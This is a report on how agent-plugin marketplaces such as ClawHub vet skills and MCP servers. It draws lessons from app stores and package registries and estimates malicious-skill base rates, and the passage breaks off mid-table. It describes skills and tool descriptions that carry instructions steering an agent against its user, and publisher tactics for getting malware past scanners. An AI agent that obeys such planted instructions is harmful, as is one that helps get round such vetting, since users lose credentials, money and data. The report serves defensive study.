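# How publishers adapt to automated vetting in agent plugin marketplaces

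## What agent plugins are and how marketplaces check them

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that acts on a user's behalf by reading files, running commands, calling online services and sending messages. Agent plugins are third-party add-ons that give an agent more instructions, tools or code. Publishers are the people or accounts that submit plugins to marketplaces, which are public catalogues that users or the agents themselves can install plugins from. ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly in early 2026. Skills.sh is another marketplace, and Anthropic and OpenAI run directories for their own products.

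OpenClaw reports that ClawHub alone handles thousands of submissions a day. Marketplaces therefore leave most of the checking to scanners, programs that inspect a package (the files a publisher submits) and flag what looks dangerous.

### What a plugin contains

The simplest agent plugin is a skill, which consists of an instruction file named SKILL.md and sometimes scripts and reference material. The agent reads a short description of each skill, then loads and follows the full instructions when a task seems to need them. Most skills contain only prose. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, provides data on 67,453 skills that were public on ClawHub on 31 May 2026. About a fifth came with any file besides SKILL.md, and a tenth included code. So a harmful skill may contain no code, only a sentence telling the agent to do something its user would not want.

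An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections. The official MCP Registry is a public catalogue of these servers. Each tool has a plain-language description that the agent reads to decide when and how to use the tool, so a dishonest publisher can put instructions for the agent in the description. A server may run on the user's computer or on a machine that the publisher controls. If it runs on the publisher's machine, the package may contain little more than an address, and the code that runs the tools stays with the publisher.

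Anthropic and OpenAI use "plugin" to mean a bundle of several components. A plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can include skills, MCP servers, additional agents and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session. Anthropic advises users to read the list of components before installing a plugin. OpenAI accepts skills and MCP servers in its public directory but requires publishers to remove hooks first.

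A plugin of any kind works with the agent's permissions. Unit 42, the threat-research group at Palo Alto Networks, attributes the danger to the lack of any barrier between a skill's instructions and the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through accounts the user has already signed the agent into. The Hacker News quotes Ian Ahl of Permiso Security, who contrasts skills with browser extensions, which run in partial isolation. He argues that a bad extension compromises one system, while a bad skill potentially compromises every system for which the agent holds credentials. The damage depends on how the user has set up the agent. In February 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found that OpenClaw had full access to the user's system unless the user turned on an optional sandbox.

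A plugin can also do harm without containing malware in the classic sense, in ways that antivirus programs are not built to catch. OpenClaw gives the examples of a skill that claims to summarise logs while a script in its package sends them elsewhere, and a well-meant skill that directs the agent to a command-line tool that erases a live system if the agent picks the wrong option.

### From submission to installation

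Suppose a publisher submits that log-summarising skill to ClawHub, where almost anyone can publish. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes the marketplace as open to publishing, and a user's guide on ClawHub lists an error message for publishers whose GitHub accounts are less than 14 days old.

OpenClaw's *Publishing* describes what happens after a publisher submits a skill. ClawHub checks that the publisher's credentials cover the owner name on the submission, then validates the skill's name, version, files and source details. It rejects submissions that fail validation and stores the rest as pending releases, which users cannot find in search, install or download while scanners examine the exact files submitted. A release stays unpublished if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out. Otherwise the skill appears in the catalogue with a page of audit results,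 which users can read before installing. Once the skill is installed, the agent can load it whenever a task matches its description.

A package can go through this route without anyone looking at it. People get involved afterwards, when a signed-in user reports a listing, a moderator hides it, or a publisher appeals.

When a marketplace vets a skill wrongly, most of the harm falls on others. If a scanner passes a malicious skill, the user loses passwords, money or private messages, and an employer may lose data if the agent runs on a work machine. Bystanders can lose money too. Unit 42 describes a skill that had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to push up the price of a token, at the expense of outsiders who bought it later. If a scanner flags a harmless skill (a false positive), it hurts an honest publisher, whose listing may be hidden until someone reviews it.

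### How scanning began on ClawHub

ClawHub had grown to more than 2,800 skills before OpenClaw announced any automatic scanning. On 1 February 2026, Koi Security published an audit of all 2,857 skills in the catalogue. Oren Yomtov, a Koi researcher, examined them with the help of an OpenClaw agent and validated every finding himself. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills, about 12 per cent of the total. Of these, 335 used nearly identical tactics, and Koi treated them as a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

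ClawHavoc skills looked professional and promised something popular. Their documentation told users to first install a prerequisite from an outside site, which was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month and which steals saved passwords, browser data, chat sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows it was a trojan that could record keystrokes. Of the skills, 111 posed as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities and 34 as trading bots for the prediction market Polymarket. Another 29 had names easily mistaken for ClawHub's own software, a trick known as typosquatting.

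Koi sells protection against this kind of threat, so it has a reason to find many examples. But it also published the name of every skill it counted, and Unit 42 notes that the security company Trend Micro separately confirmed skills on ClawHub that delivered Atomic Stealer. By 16 February, Koi had raised its count to 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The count had more than doubled, but the share had fallen below 8 per cent because the marketplace had almost quadrupled in size. Other firms used other methods and found different shares.

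OpenClaw first added a way for users to report suspicious skills. On 7 February it announced a partnership with VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files with many antivirus engines. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub computed a digital fingerprint of each package and looked it up in VirusTotal's records. If VirusTotal had no analysis of the package, ClawHub uploaded it, and a language model summarised what the instructions and code did from a security point of view. ClawHub automatically approved skills rated benign, added a warning to those rated suspicious but left them available, and blocked downloads of those rated malicious. It also rescanned every active skill daily.

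In this first version, the scan ran in the background after the publisher had released the skill. OpenClaw now completes its checks before a release goes out. It called the partnership "not a silver bullet" and warned that a skill that misdirects an agent in plain language would match no virus signature. To cover that gap, it built its own reviewer, an OpenAI Codex agent instructed to look for the agent-specific risks on a list from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues security weaknesses. On 1 June it added SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner for agent skills.

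Unit 42 searched ClawHub from February to May 2026, when VirusTotal and OpenClaw's reviewer did most of the screening, and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. One account published two of them on 17 May. Both delivered a password stealer to Mac users through a false prerequisite, as ClawHavoc had done more than three months earlier. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. These five cases do not show how often scanners miss malicious skills, because Unit 42 did not set out to measure that. The two Mac skills are more troubling than the other three because they repeated a publicly documented pattern.

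### The ClawHub pipeline

Koc and colleagues divide the process as it stood on 31 May into four stages: scan, evaluate, skill card and sign. They work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they are describing a system that their own organisations built.

In the scan stage, three tools examine the package. A static analysis tool searches the files, without running them, for patterns such as dangerous commands, access to stored credentials or untrusted download sources. VirusTotal provides results from about seventy antivirus engines and its reputation records for files and web addresses. SkillSpector combines fixed rules with a language model that reads the instructions and declared capabilities, and it reports problems such as excessive permissions or a mismatch between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour. SkillSpector's findings are advisory and block nothing by themselves.

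ClawScan handles the evaluate stage. It is a language-model judge, a scanner that uses a language model to assess whether a plugin's text and code look harmful. ClawScan receives the output of all three tools, which seldom flag the same skills, along with each skill's origin, metadata and moderation history, and then issues the verdict. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6 per cent of the verdicts in the data that Koc and colleagues released.

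| Verdict | Skills on 31 May 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 61.9% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 37.8% |
| Malicious | 206 | 0.3% |

These are the judge's decisions rather than human findings, and Koc and colleagues decline to estimate from them how many skills are in fact malicious. "Suspicious" means that users should read a skill before trusting it. The judge gave that verdict to a Roku remote control from a known OpenClaw maintainer, objecting to control channels that the skill's description did not properly disclose. "Malicious" covers more than malware. A browser-automation skill received that verdict because its publisher promoted it as a way around websites' defences against bots, although it may not have harmed the person who installed it.

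The third stage produces a skill card, a document that records who published the skill, what it can do, what ClawScan found and where the files came from. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub verifies these entries itself rather than copying them from the publisher's description. Signing, which would attach a cryptographic mark to the approved skill, was only a proposal at the end of May.

The pipeline keeps changing. OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the current guide for users, lists SkillSpector, a scanner called A.I.G from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, and ClawScan's own risk analysis. An earlier copy of the guide listed VirusTotal instead of A.I.G. Instead of the three verdicts, users now see a status (Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, with Pending and Error for unfinished audits) and a separate risk level of low, medium or high. The risk level measures how much power the plugin would have if it worked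 as intended, so a legitimate tool that publishes posts from a user's account can still carry a medium risk.

ClawScan assesses what a skill will do from the package's files alone, without running it, according to a sample audit page from ClawHub (2026). By July 2026 OpenClaw had released ClawScan as an open tool, so honest publishers can use it to find and fix problems before submitting, but dishonest publishers can use it too.

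### The directories of Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies involve more people in vetting than ClawHub does. A publisher who submits to Anthropic's directory must show through a linked GitHub account that they have the right to change the source repository, and must answer questions about how the plugin handles personal data. Anthropic then validates the newest version and runs a security scan, which ends in a pass, a failure or a hold for a human reviewer. By default, even a version that passes goes live only when an Anthropic reviewer publishes it, though Anthropic can relax this for later versions. An organisation may create at most ten submissions in 24 hours, a limit that suits a directory with human reviewers. Anthropic's public listing page has an older description of a less thorough process, in which Anthropic calls its check of community submissions "basic automated review" and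 reserves a further quality and safety review for plugins with a "Verified" badge.

These checks apply to Anthropic's own directory. A Claude Code user can also give the address of a marketplace that someone else runs to add it, then install plugins from it.

OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires publishers to verify their identity, as an individual or a business, before they can submit. Every skill in the package must pass safety and security scans. A publisher who includes an MCP server must also prove control of its web domain, let OpenAI scan the server's tools, and supply a test account with five cases in which the plugin should work and three in which it should decline to act. OpenAI's reviewers use these to test the plugin before they approve it. After publication, OpenAI scans the hosted server daily, and changes to its tools can go live without a new submission once automated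 checks pass. OpenAI does not recognise a listing or approval from Anthropic, so a publisher who wants to be listed in both directories must go through both reviews.

Software makes the first decision in all three places, and on ClawHub it usually makes the final one too. Koi's researchers had tracked attacks on the package registries npm and PyPI and on browser-extension stores, and they saw the same pattern on ClawHub. A catalogue with permissive publishing grows quickly, and then attackers publish entries whose names imitate popular ones. The older marketplaces also adopted automatic checks, and some publishers learned to pass them with unsafe software. Do publishers game the vetting of agent plugins in the same way, and if so, which steps fail first?

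## What happened when app stores and package registries began scanning

App stores and package registries had to vet submissions at scale long before ClawHub did, and their publishers have had years to adapt to the checks. Most of the public evidence comes from the companies that run the checks or from researchers who got past them. Few sources measure how much harm a check prevented.

### Mobile app stores

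Android Market, which later became Google Play, also let developers publish apps without prior approval. In February 2012 Google's head of Android engineering revealed in *Android and Security* (Lockheimer, 2012) that the company had been scanning the store with a service codenamed Bouncer. Bouncer checked each uploaded app for known malware and compared it with apps Google had already analysed. It then ran the app in a simulated phone on Google's servers to look for hidden harmful behaviour, a step that ClawHub's judge leaves out. Bouncer also scanned apps already in the store and examined new developer accounts to stop banned developers from signing up again.

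Lockheimer reported that downloads of potentially malicious apps fell by 40 per cent between the first and second halves of 2011. The total fell even though Android was growing quickly and security companies were reporting more malicious apps. But Google could count only downloads of apps it had recognised as potentially malicious, and Lockheimer did not say when Bouncer had started running, so it is unclear how much of the fall Bouncer caused.

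Later in 2012 the security researchers Jon Oberheide and Charlie Miller got a malicious app past Bouncer and into the store, according to iTnews' *Security boffins slip past Google Bouncer*. The two helped Google develop a fix. Oberheide thought Bouncer might not yet catch skilled attackers but expected Google to keep improving it.

Apple reviews every app before release, partly with human reviewers, but they cannot catch harm that appears only after the review. In *Jekyll on iOS* (2013), Wang, Lu and colleagues reported that their own app passed Apple's review and then attacked a controlled group of test devices.

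In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that their publishers had changed after approval to commit financial fraud, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). The publishers had submitted them as ordinary games or utilities, such as a puzzle or a calculator. iClarified's *Apple Blocked $2.2 Billion in Fraudulent App Store Transactions in 2025* (2026) names the Freecash app as a recent case. Apple uses AI to flag suspicious changes in updates for its human reviewers, but it does not report how long the removed apps stayed in the store or how many people installed them.

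Apple reviewed more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million. It rejected over 371,000 for copying other apps, spamming or misleading users, and over 22,000 for containing hidden or undocumented features. It also closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns and refused more than 138,000 enrolments. Google runs over 10,000 safety checks on each app it publishes on Google Play and continues to check apps afterwards. heise online's *Google* and Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* set its 2025 results beside those of earlier years:

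| Year | Apps Google kept off Google Play | Developer accounts Google banned |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.28 million | 333,000 |
| 2024 | 2.36 million | 158,000 |
| 2025 | 1.75 million | 80,000 |

These figures count only what the reviewers caught, so they don't measure how well the reviews work. Many rejections also have nothing to do with malware. Apple's total includes spam and privacy violations, and Google counts every breach of its policies. One person can open several accounts, so the number of banned accounts exceeds the number of banned people by an unknown margin.

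The fall in Google's figures is just as hard to interpret. Google credits preventive measures such as verifying developers' identities, and it may be right, but attackers may also have moved elsewhere or found methods the checks miss. Google's Play Protect, which scans apps on Android phones, identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in 2025. An operator would have to examine a sample of approved apps to learn what gets through, and neither company reported results from such a sample in its account of the year.

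Honest developers have also had to adapt. Before developers submit an app, Google now checks it for common reasons for rejection, including misused permissions and broken privacy policy links. Its tools also give developers policy feedback while they write code. Google plans to extend identity verification to developers who distribute Android apps outside Google Play, with a lighter account for students and hobbyists who share apps with a limited number of devices.

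Koc and colleagues cite research which found that a large share of rule-breaking extensions in browser-extension stores resembled ones the stores had already vetted, and that such extensions stayed available after discovery. An operator can reduce this problem by comparing each submission with its earlier decisions. Bouncer did so in 2012, and Apple's reviewers now use software that looks for similar apps.

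### Package registries and the cost of false alarms

Programmers use an installer to download packages from registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A program may rely on hundreds of packages written by strangers, and a malicious one can run code on the programmer's computer as soon as the installer fetches it.

PyPI added automated malware checks in February 2020, and its administrators switched them off about two years later. For *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022), Vu, Newman and Meyers interviewed two people from the PyPI maintainer community and an academic security researcher about what such checks would need to do. They also ran the checks on 168 known malicious packages, 1,430 popular ones and 986 chosen at random. Few, if any, of the popular and random packages were malicious. PyPI's checks covered only the script that runs when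 a package installs, so the researchers also ran them on every Python file. The table gives the share of packages that set off at least one alert.

| Packages | Installation script only | All Python files |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 58.9% | 85.7% |
| Popular | 33.2% | 94.2% |
| Random | 14.9% | 67.8% |

Scanning every file caught more malware, but it flagged popular packages more often than malicious ones. Harmless software also connects to the internet and starts other programs, and popular packages contain far more code that can match a rule. Two other tools, one from Microsoft, had even higher false-positive rates. Requiring several alerts before flagging a package reduced false positives but let too much malware through.

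Even the lowest false-positive rate in the table, 14.9 per cent, was far too high for PyPI. The registry received about 20,000 releases a week, so that rate would have produced almost 3,000 false alerts. Reviewing them at a minute each would have taken about 50 hours, but administrators, many of them volunteers, were willing to spend only about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. They considered even 0.01 per cent too high.

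The administrators wanted a tool that would clear away crude, frequent attacks without taking much of their time. They believed skilled attackers could always get past automated checks, and they pointed out that many malicious packages had almost no real downloads. In practice, outside security companies and independent researchers did the scanning with their own tools, sorted through the false alarms and reported what they found, in exchange for publicity. PyPI took down about 20 packages a week. Koi's audit of ClawHub followed the same model.

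Scanners have improved since then. *MalGuard* (2025) tested a PyPI scanner of the same name on all 64,348 packages uploaded between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. The scanner flagged 144 packages, and manual review confirmed 113 as malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were test packages and six were pranks. The false-positive rate was about 0.05 per cent, still five times what PyPI's administrators had called too high. But the scanner raised only about 26 alerts a week, which a person could review in under half an hour. Nobody reviewed the packages that the scanner passed, so the test does not show how many malicious ones it missed.

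GitHub, which owns the npm registry, scans every package version, and a person reviews each detection before GitHub acts on it. The registry receives more than 30,000 packages each day, hundreds of which contain malicious code. GitHub calculates that a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily. Human review protects honest publishers from this, but it delays action against malicious packages.

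### Attackers turn to trusted packages

Attackers had several ways to reach victims through package registries. In *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020) manually analysed 174 malicious packages that attackers had used on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the Ruby registry, between November 2015 and November 2019. They mapped how malicious code gets into a victim's software dependencies, and when and under what conditions it runs. Some of it does not run at installation, so a check that covers only installation misses it. The collection contains only detected packages, so it cannot show what share of all attacks used each method.

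An attacker can also gain control of a package that people already use. In 2018 a new maintainer took over event-stream, a JavaScript package, and added code that stole information from Bitcoin wallets. According to Vu and colleagues, the package averaged nearly two million downloads a week, and the theft went unnoticed for almost two months. Its record had been clean, so users could not have spotted the danger from its reputation.

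By September 2025 attackers had automated this approach with Shai-Hulud, a worm, which is malware that spreads by itself. GitHub describes a year of attacks in which malware stole credentials from developers' systems, both to infect more packages and to use later. Each infected release came from an account that users had reason to trust.

GitHub responded mainly by making publishing credentials harder to steal and less useful to a thief. These credentials include tokens, which are secret strings that let software publish on a developer's behalf. From mid-October 2025, new tokens that can publish to npm expired after seven days by default and 90 days at most, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). Previously the default was 30 days, and developers could create tokens that never expired. iTnews' *GitHub acts on npm security after Shai-Hulud worm attack* reports that developers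 who publish from their own computers also need a second proof of identity, and that they can limit each token to particular packages. GitHub also encouraged "trusted publishing", in which an automated build service proves its identity to npm at each release, so there is no long-lived token to steal.

Honest publishers supported GitHub's npm security plan but worried about the work it would create. Gooding (2025), in *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub's New npm Security Plan*, records their concerns about automated releases, support for large organisations and token management. Tokens that expire weekly are a nuisance for maintainers whose releases run unattended, and GitHub told maintainers to plan for replacing tokens more often.

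Account takeovers continued. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a new worm in more than 400 packages on 5 August 2026. The two billion refers to the packages' usual traffic, not to installs of infected versions. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, gave a count more than three times as high from the security company Aikido. Aikido traced the attack to compromised GitHub accounts behind popular libraries, including Keyv and Cacheable. A day earlier, *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) described credential-stealing malware that spread from one compromised account to hundreds of packages, probably in the same attack.

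Later that month, attackers published ten malicious versions of the tool OpenAPI React Query Codegen. All ten had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Provenance is verifiable evidence of who built a package and from what source. It can expose a package that someone built elsewhere and passed off as official, but it does not establish that the source or the build was safe. The attacks of August 2026 show that the new rules did not end takeovers, but not how many takeovers the rules prevented.

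Attackers do not always need a popular package. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign called MALFEX that has published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023. Some of the 40,000 downloads probably came from automated copying of the registry, which Vu and colleagues found inflates download counts on PyPI.

### Voice assistants and ChatGPT plugins

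Amazon's Alexa voice assistant had an early marketplace for software that people control by conversation. Amazon calls its third-party voice apps skills, but they are unrelated to the SKILL.md files on ClawHub. *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, by Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, examined Amazon's certification process and 90,194 voice apps collected from seven national stores in January 2020. Amazon repeated its checks if a publisher changed an app's settings or the phrases it responded to, but not if the publisher changed the server code that decided what the app said. The researchers' own trip planner passed certification and afterwards began asking users for their phone numbers. To close the gap, Amazon would have had to recheck the server's responses after approval.

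If a voice app used Amazon's permission system to obtain details such as a name or address, Amazon required it to link to a privacy policy. But an app could also ask for these details aloud, and Amazon relied on publishers to declare what they collected. Lentzsch and colleagues identified 166 voice apps that asked aloud, 99 of which had no privacy policy. A publisher might ask aloud for convenience, without meaning to avoid the rule, but users lost the protection either way. Amazon could have checked for such requests by comparing the kinds of answer an app was built to accept with the permissions it declared.

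Changing content was still a problem four years later. *Alexa Is Dynamic Content Safe* (2025) examined content that can alter a voice app's responses without new code or a new release. Alexa keeps no record of versions for outsiders to compare, so these changes are hard to see.

ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI introduced in March 2023, were closer to today's agent plugins. Each had a description for users and a separate one for the language model, which used it to decide when to call the plugin. The plugins ran on their publishers' servers. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) examined the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023 by reading their descriptions and technical specifications, then installing and trying out plugins that looked risky.

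Iqbal and colleagues counted 35 plugins that could harvest user data and 27 that could hijack a user's account on another service. One, which managed remote computers, asked users directly for passwords or private keys. Another exported conversations as PDF files. In the researchers' test, it sent the user's credentials to the publisher's server with the rest of the conversation, although its privacy policy stated that it collected no personal information. The researchers stress that many of the risky designs may have come from bugs or poor practice, so the counts do not show how many publishers meant harm.

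OpenAI reviewed plugins and said it would remove any that changed after approval. Iqbal and colleagues judged the review "frail" and noted that a plugin's description could still change after approval. When they reported their findings, OpenAI thanked them but replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. At least one publisher told the researchers that it had already reported a problem only OpenAI could fix, and that OpenAI had not fixed it. OpenAI's current directory deals with changes after approval more directly, by scanning hosted servers daily.

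### Where agent plugins differ

Scanners for apps and packages look mainly for harmful code, but most skills on ClawHub contain no code. A rule can search a package for a command that opens a network connection. A sentence that tells an agent to send a file to an outside address is harder to judge, because the user may have installed the skill for that purpose. Whether the instruction is harmful depends on what the publisher promised and what the agent can access. Koc and colleagues therefore treat research on package malware as necessary background but an insufficient model for skills. PyPI had trouble with false positives because harmless and malicious packages use some of the same code, and ordinary instructions are likely to be at least as ambiguous.

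The second difference is how much damage malware can do if the scanner misses it. Lockheimer pointed out that, besides scanning apps with Bouncer, Android isolated each app from the rest of the phone, made it request permissions, and allowed Google to remove malware remotely. These protections limited the damage from an app that got past the scanner. An agent plugin shares the agent's permissions, so an operator who copies app-store scanning without the isolation gets much weaker protection.

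Package registries are a closer comparison than app stores because packages, like agent plugins, run with the programmer's permissions. The npm worms show what attackers do with the credentials they find. Unlike those worms, though, a malicious skill doesn't need code to steal credentials.

The same publisher responses recur across these older marketplaces. The table pairs each response with a countermeasure and its measured effect, where there is one. "Delay" means the software stays the same but does harm only later, and "change later" means the publisher alters it after approval.

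| Response | Where it appeared | Countermeasure | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide harmful behaviour from the check | Android, App Store | Run the software in isolation and compare it with known malware | Potentially malicious downloads fell 40% within 2011, by Google's count; Bouncer's share is unclear |
| Delay the harm until after the check | npm, PyPI, RubyGems | Recheck software after publication | None found |
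| Imitate other software | App Store, browser extensions | Compare submissions with earlier ones | Apple rejected over 371,000 copies, spam and misleading submissions in 2025; the number it missed is unknown |
| Change later | App Store, Alexa, ChatGPT plugins | Review updates and recheck publishers' servers | Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025, after they had passed review |
| Return under a new account | Android | Verify identities and examine new accounts | Google's bans fell from 333,000 in 2023 to 80,000 in 2025, for reasons that remain unclear |
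| Take over a trusted account | npm | Require a second proof of identity and shorten the life of tokens | None found; takeovers continued in August 2026 |

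## How common malicious plugins are, and what a threshold costs

Lowering a scanner's threshold, the level of suspicion at which it flags a plugin, catches more malware but produces more false positives. The number of missed malicious plugins and false positives also depends on the base rate, the share of plugins that are malicious. Estimates of the base rate published in 2026 range from 0.16 per cent to about 17 per cent, and cover skills rather than MCP servers.

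### Who counted what

The highest estimates date from the first week of February 2026, just before OpenClaw started scanning ClawHub. Koi's audit put the malicious share at 12 per cent. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* put it at around 17 per cent of the skills it analysed that week, but Bitdefender did not state how many there were or how it chose them. If it began with skills that already looked suspicious, the share for the whole catalogue would be lower.

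Researchers at Snyk, another security company, scanned almost the same catalogue as Koi. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub. Their scanner found at least one critical issue, such as hidden instructions or a suspicious download, in 534 skills (13.4 per cent). These may include false positives. The researchers confirmed by hand that 76 skills (1.9 per cent) were malicious, but this is a minimum because they did not have time to review every flagged skill.

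The lowest estimate comes from a larger and slightly earlier sample. In January 2026 Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two catalogues that index public GitHub repositories. They counted a skill as malicious only if it misbehaved in a test run and two researchers independently judged the abuse deliberate. That left 157 skills, or 0.16 per cent, which they call a lower bound. They also reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed suspects and found that 1.9 per cent were attacks the test had missed. If that rate held for all 4,130, it would add about 78 skills and raise the estimate to 0.24 per cent.

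ClawHub classed 206 of 67,453 skills (0.3 per cent) as malicious. The true share could be higher or lower, because ClawHub's judge counts some policy breaches as malicious and Unit 42 found that ClawHub misses some malicious skills.

Two later counts were published without the total number of skills. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (May 2026) reports 969 malicious skills on ClawHub and skills.sh, after JFrog's researchers filtered out many false positives. Together, the two marketplaces listed about 105,000 skills in early March, which would make the share roughly 0.9 per cent. This is only a guide, because JFrog may have included skills that the marketplaces had already removed.

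Acronis, which also sells security software, counted more than 575 malicious skills on ClawHub. Pogorelec (2026) reported the figure in November in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*. SecurityWeek had already reported close to 600 skills from 13 publisher accounts in the spring, so the November figure does not describe a new wave. According to Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills*, one account had published 334 of the skills Acronis counted and another 199. Bitdefender also attributed 199 skills to an account with the same name as the second, and several skills it listed under the first account are also on Koi's list. The companies were counting many of the same skills, so their totals should not be added together.

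The most recent study, *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), scanned 6,309 skills from ClawHub and skillsmp.com in July and August 2026. A language model classified 206 of them as malicious and another 132 as suspicious. The number of malicious skills is the same as in ClawHub's data by coincidence.

| Who counted | When | Sample | What counted as malicious | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
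| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | 98,380 skills on skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Deliberate abuse, seen in a test run and confirmed by two people | 157 (0.16%) |
| Koi | 1 February | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Malicious skills, each checked by a researcher | 341 (12%) |
| Bitdefender | First week of February | OpenClaw skills, number not stated | Malicious behaviour, as judged by the company | About 17% |
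| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February | 3,984 skills, nearly all on ClawHub | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February | The same 3,984 skills | Any critical issue, found by a scanner | 534 (13.4%) |
| Koi | 16 February | More than 10,700 skills on ClawHub | Malicious, as judged by the company | 824 (under 8%) |
| Acronis | Spring | ClawHub, total not stated | Skills that delivered malware | Over 575 |
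| JFrog | May | ClawHub and skills.sh, total not stated | Malicious after filtering by researchers | 969 |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 67,453 public skills on ClawHub | Verdict of an automated judge | 206 (0.3%) |
| Pandey and colleagues | July–August | 6,309 skills of middling popularity | Score from a language model | 206 (3.3%) |

### Why the results differ a hundredfold

One campaign, ClawHavoc, explains most of the gap between Koi's figure and the lowest ones. Without its 335 skills, Koi's audit would have found six malicious skills in the catalogue, or 0.2 per cent, which is close to the results of Liu and colleagues and of ClawHub's judge. Liu and colleagues also found that one actor published 54 per cent of their confirmed cases, using a template that impersonated one brand after another. A few publishers can multiply the base rate within days, and the rate falls again once the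 marketplace deletes their accounts. ClawHub's May figure covers only skills that were still public after almost four months of scanning and removals.

Differing definitions explain much of the remaining variation between estimates. A malicious plugin is one that its publisher built to do harm. A vulnerable plugin may come from an honest publisher but let someone else do harm. For example, a skill that summarises web pages may lead an agent to obey instructions that a stranger has planted on one of them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7 per cent of ClawHub skills handled content from outside sources, and they state that this does not in itself make a skill malicious. Pandey and colleagues measured intent and exposure separately. They found that 49 per cent of the skills carried some risk, but only 5.4 per cent had a suspicious or malicious verdict. Four in five of the skills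 with the highest exposure had neither verdict. Articles could therefore cite this study for either "half of all skills" or "one in twenty".

Researchers who look only for malice still disagree about how to classify security-testing tools, which attackers can also use. Liu and colleagues treated these tools as legitimate if they did what they advertised. Pandey and colleagues included offensive tools among the skills with signs of a threat, and these made up about a third of that group. Both teams sampled skillsmp.com. Liu and colleagues confirmed 136 malicious skills among 73,193 (0.19 per cent), while Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 260 of 3,947 (6.6 per cent), a share 35 times as high. The difference in definition does not explain the whole gap, because Pandey and colleagues also sampled half a year later and left out skills that hardly anyone used. They had not finished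 their human review of the flagged skills, so they did not report how many flags were correct.

The measured rate also depends on the scanner used. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 (31 per cent) were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 (0.12 per cent) were flagged by all five. The same data can therefore give estimates more than 250-fold apart, depending on how many scanners must agree.

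Holzbauer and colleagues then took a sample of skills that two scanners had both flagged and checked whether each fitted the documentation and code in the GitHub project it came from. Of 2,887 cases, 15 (0.52 per cent) still looked suspicious. That figure is a share of flagged skills, so, like the 31 per cent, it is not a base rate. Two reviewers also examined 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged all of them benign.

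In a marketplace that already scans and removes plugins, it is reasonable to assume a base rate well below 1 per cent for outright malware, though the rate is much higher during a campaign. An operator who also wants to keep out dual-use tools can expect a base rate of a few per cent.

### Most alarms are false when malware is rare

Suppose a scanner catches 97 per cent of malicious plugins and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. These rates are illustrative. Suppose also that it scans ClawHub as it stood on 31 May, and that the 206 malicious verdicts were all correct and complete.

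The scanner catches 97 per cent of the 206 malicious skills, which is about 200. It also flags 2 per cent of the other 67,247 skills, which is about 1,345. Of the 1,545 alarms, only 13 per cent are right. The general rule, with *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of malicious plugins the scanner detects and *f* for its false-positive rate, is:

share of alarms that are right = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

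When *b* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *d* because harmless plugins vastly outnumber malicious ones. Raising the detection rate from 97 to 100 per cent would add six true alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent would remove almost 1,280 false alarms, and about 75 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct.

The next table applies the same scanner to other estimates of the base rate.

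| Base rate | Right alarms at 2% false positives | Right alarms at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (Liu and colleagues) | 7% | 61% |
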